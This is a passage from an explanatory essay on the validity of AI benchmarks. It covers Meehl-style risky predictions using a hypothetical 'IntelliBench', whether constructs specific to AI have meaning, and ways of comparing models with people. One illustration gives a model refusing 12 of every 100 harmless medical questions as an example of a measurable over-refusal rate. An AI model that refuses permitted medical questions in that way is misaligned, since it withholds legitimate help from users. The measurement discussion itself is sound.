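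Sühr and colleagues, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, also want theories to face tests they could fail. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose creators cite its correlation with existing intelligence benchmarks as evidence that it measures general intelligence. If the existing benchmarks mostly reflect how much computation developers used in training, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench does too. A riskier prediction would be that, among models trained with equal computation, those with higher IntelliBench scores learn unfamiliar tasks faster. If they did not, that would be evidence against the creators' claim.

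### Would AI-specific constructs still mean anything?

A critic can object that scores on such constructs are meaningless to most people. A client understands "in the top tenth of bar candidates" but not "a guardedness score of 3.8". Romero and colleagues consider comparisons with people essential for deciding when AI can take over human tasks and for informing policymakers, since everyone has some idea of what people can do.

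Human test scores also had to acquire their meaning, through laws like those in Cronbach and Meehl's network. A score of 31 on an anxiety scale is informative only because psychologists know how people with that score tend to behave. Measures designed for AI can become informative in the same way, and some need no reference group. If a model refuses 12 of every 100 harmless medical questions, for example, a hospital manager can understand that result without knowing how often doctors refuse such questions.

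Comparisons with humans can also describe the tasks instead of the test-taker. For example, "This model succeeds half the time on tasks that 3% of adults can do" relates a model's performance to people without implying that the model has a human trait. Romero and colleagues want to make such statements possible, but their estimates for the world's population are still too rough to support a figure as exact as 3%.

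Sühr and colleagues argue that a test of "machine intelligence" should correlate strongly with indicators of human intelligence, because readers will assume that "intelligence" has its usual meaning. Researchers who choose a new name for what they measure avoid this requirement but have to establish the name's meaning themselves.

The objection is strongest against constructs that have no human reference and predict little. Contreras's guardedness scale measures one such construct, since no human norms exist for it and its scores do not predict how cautious people find a model. He offers the questionnaire as a way to study how training shapes models' descriptions of themselves, not to predict their behavior.
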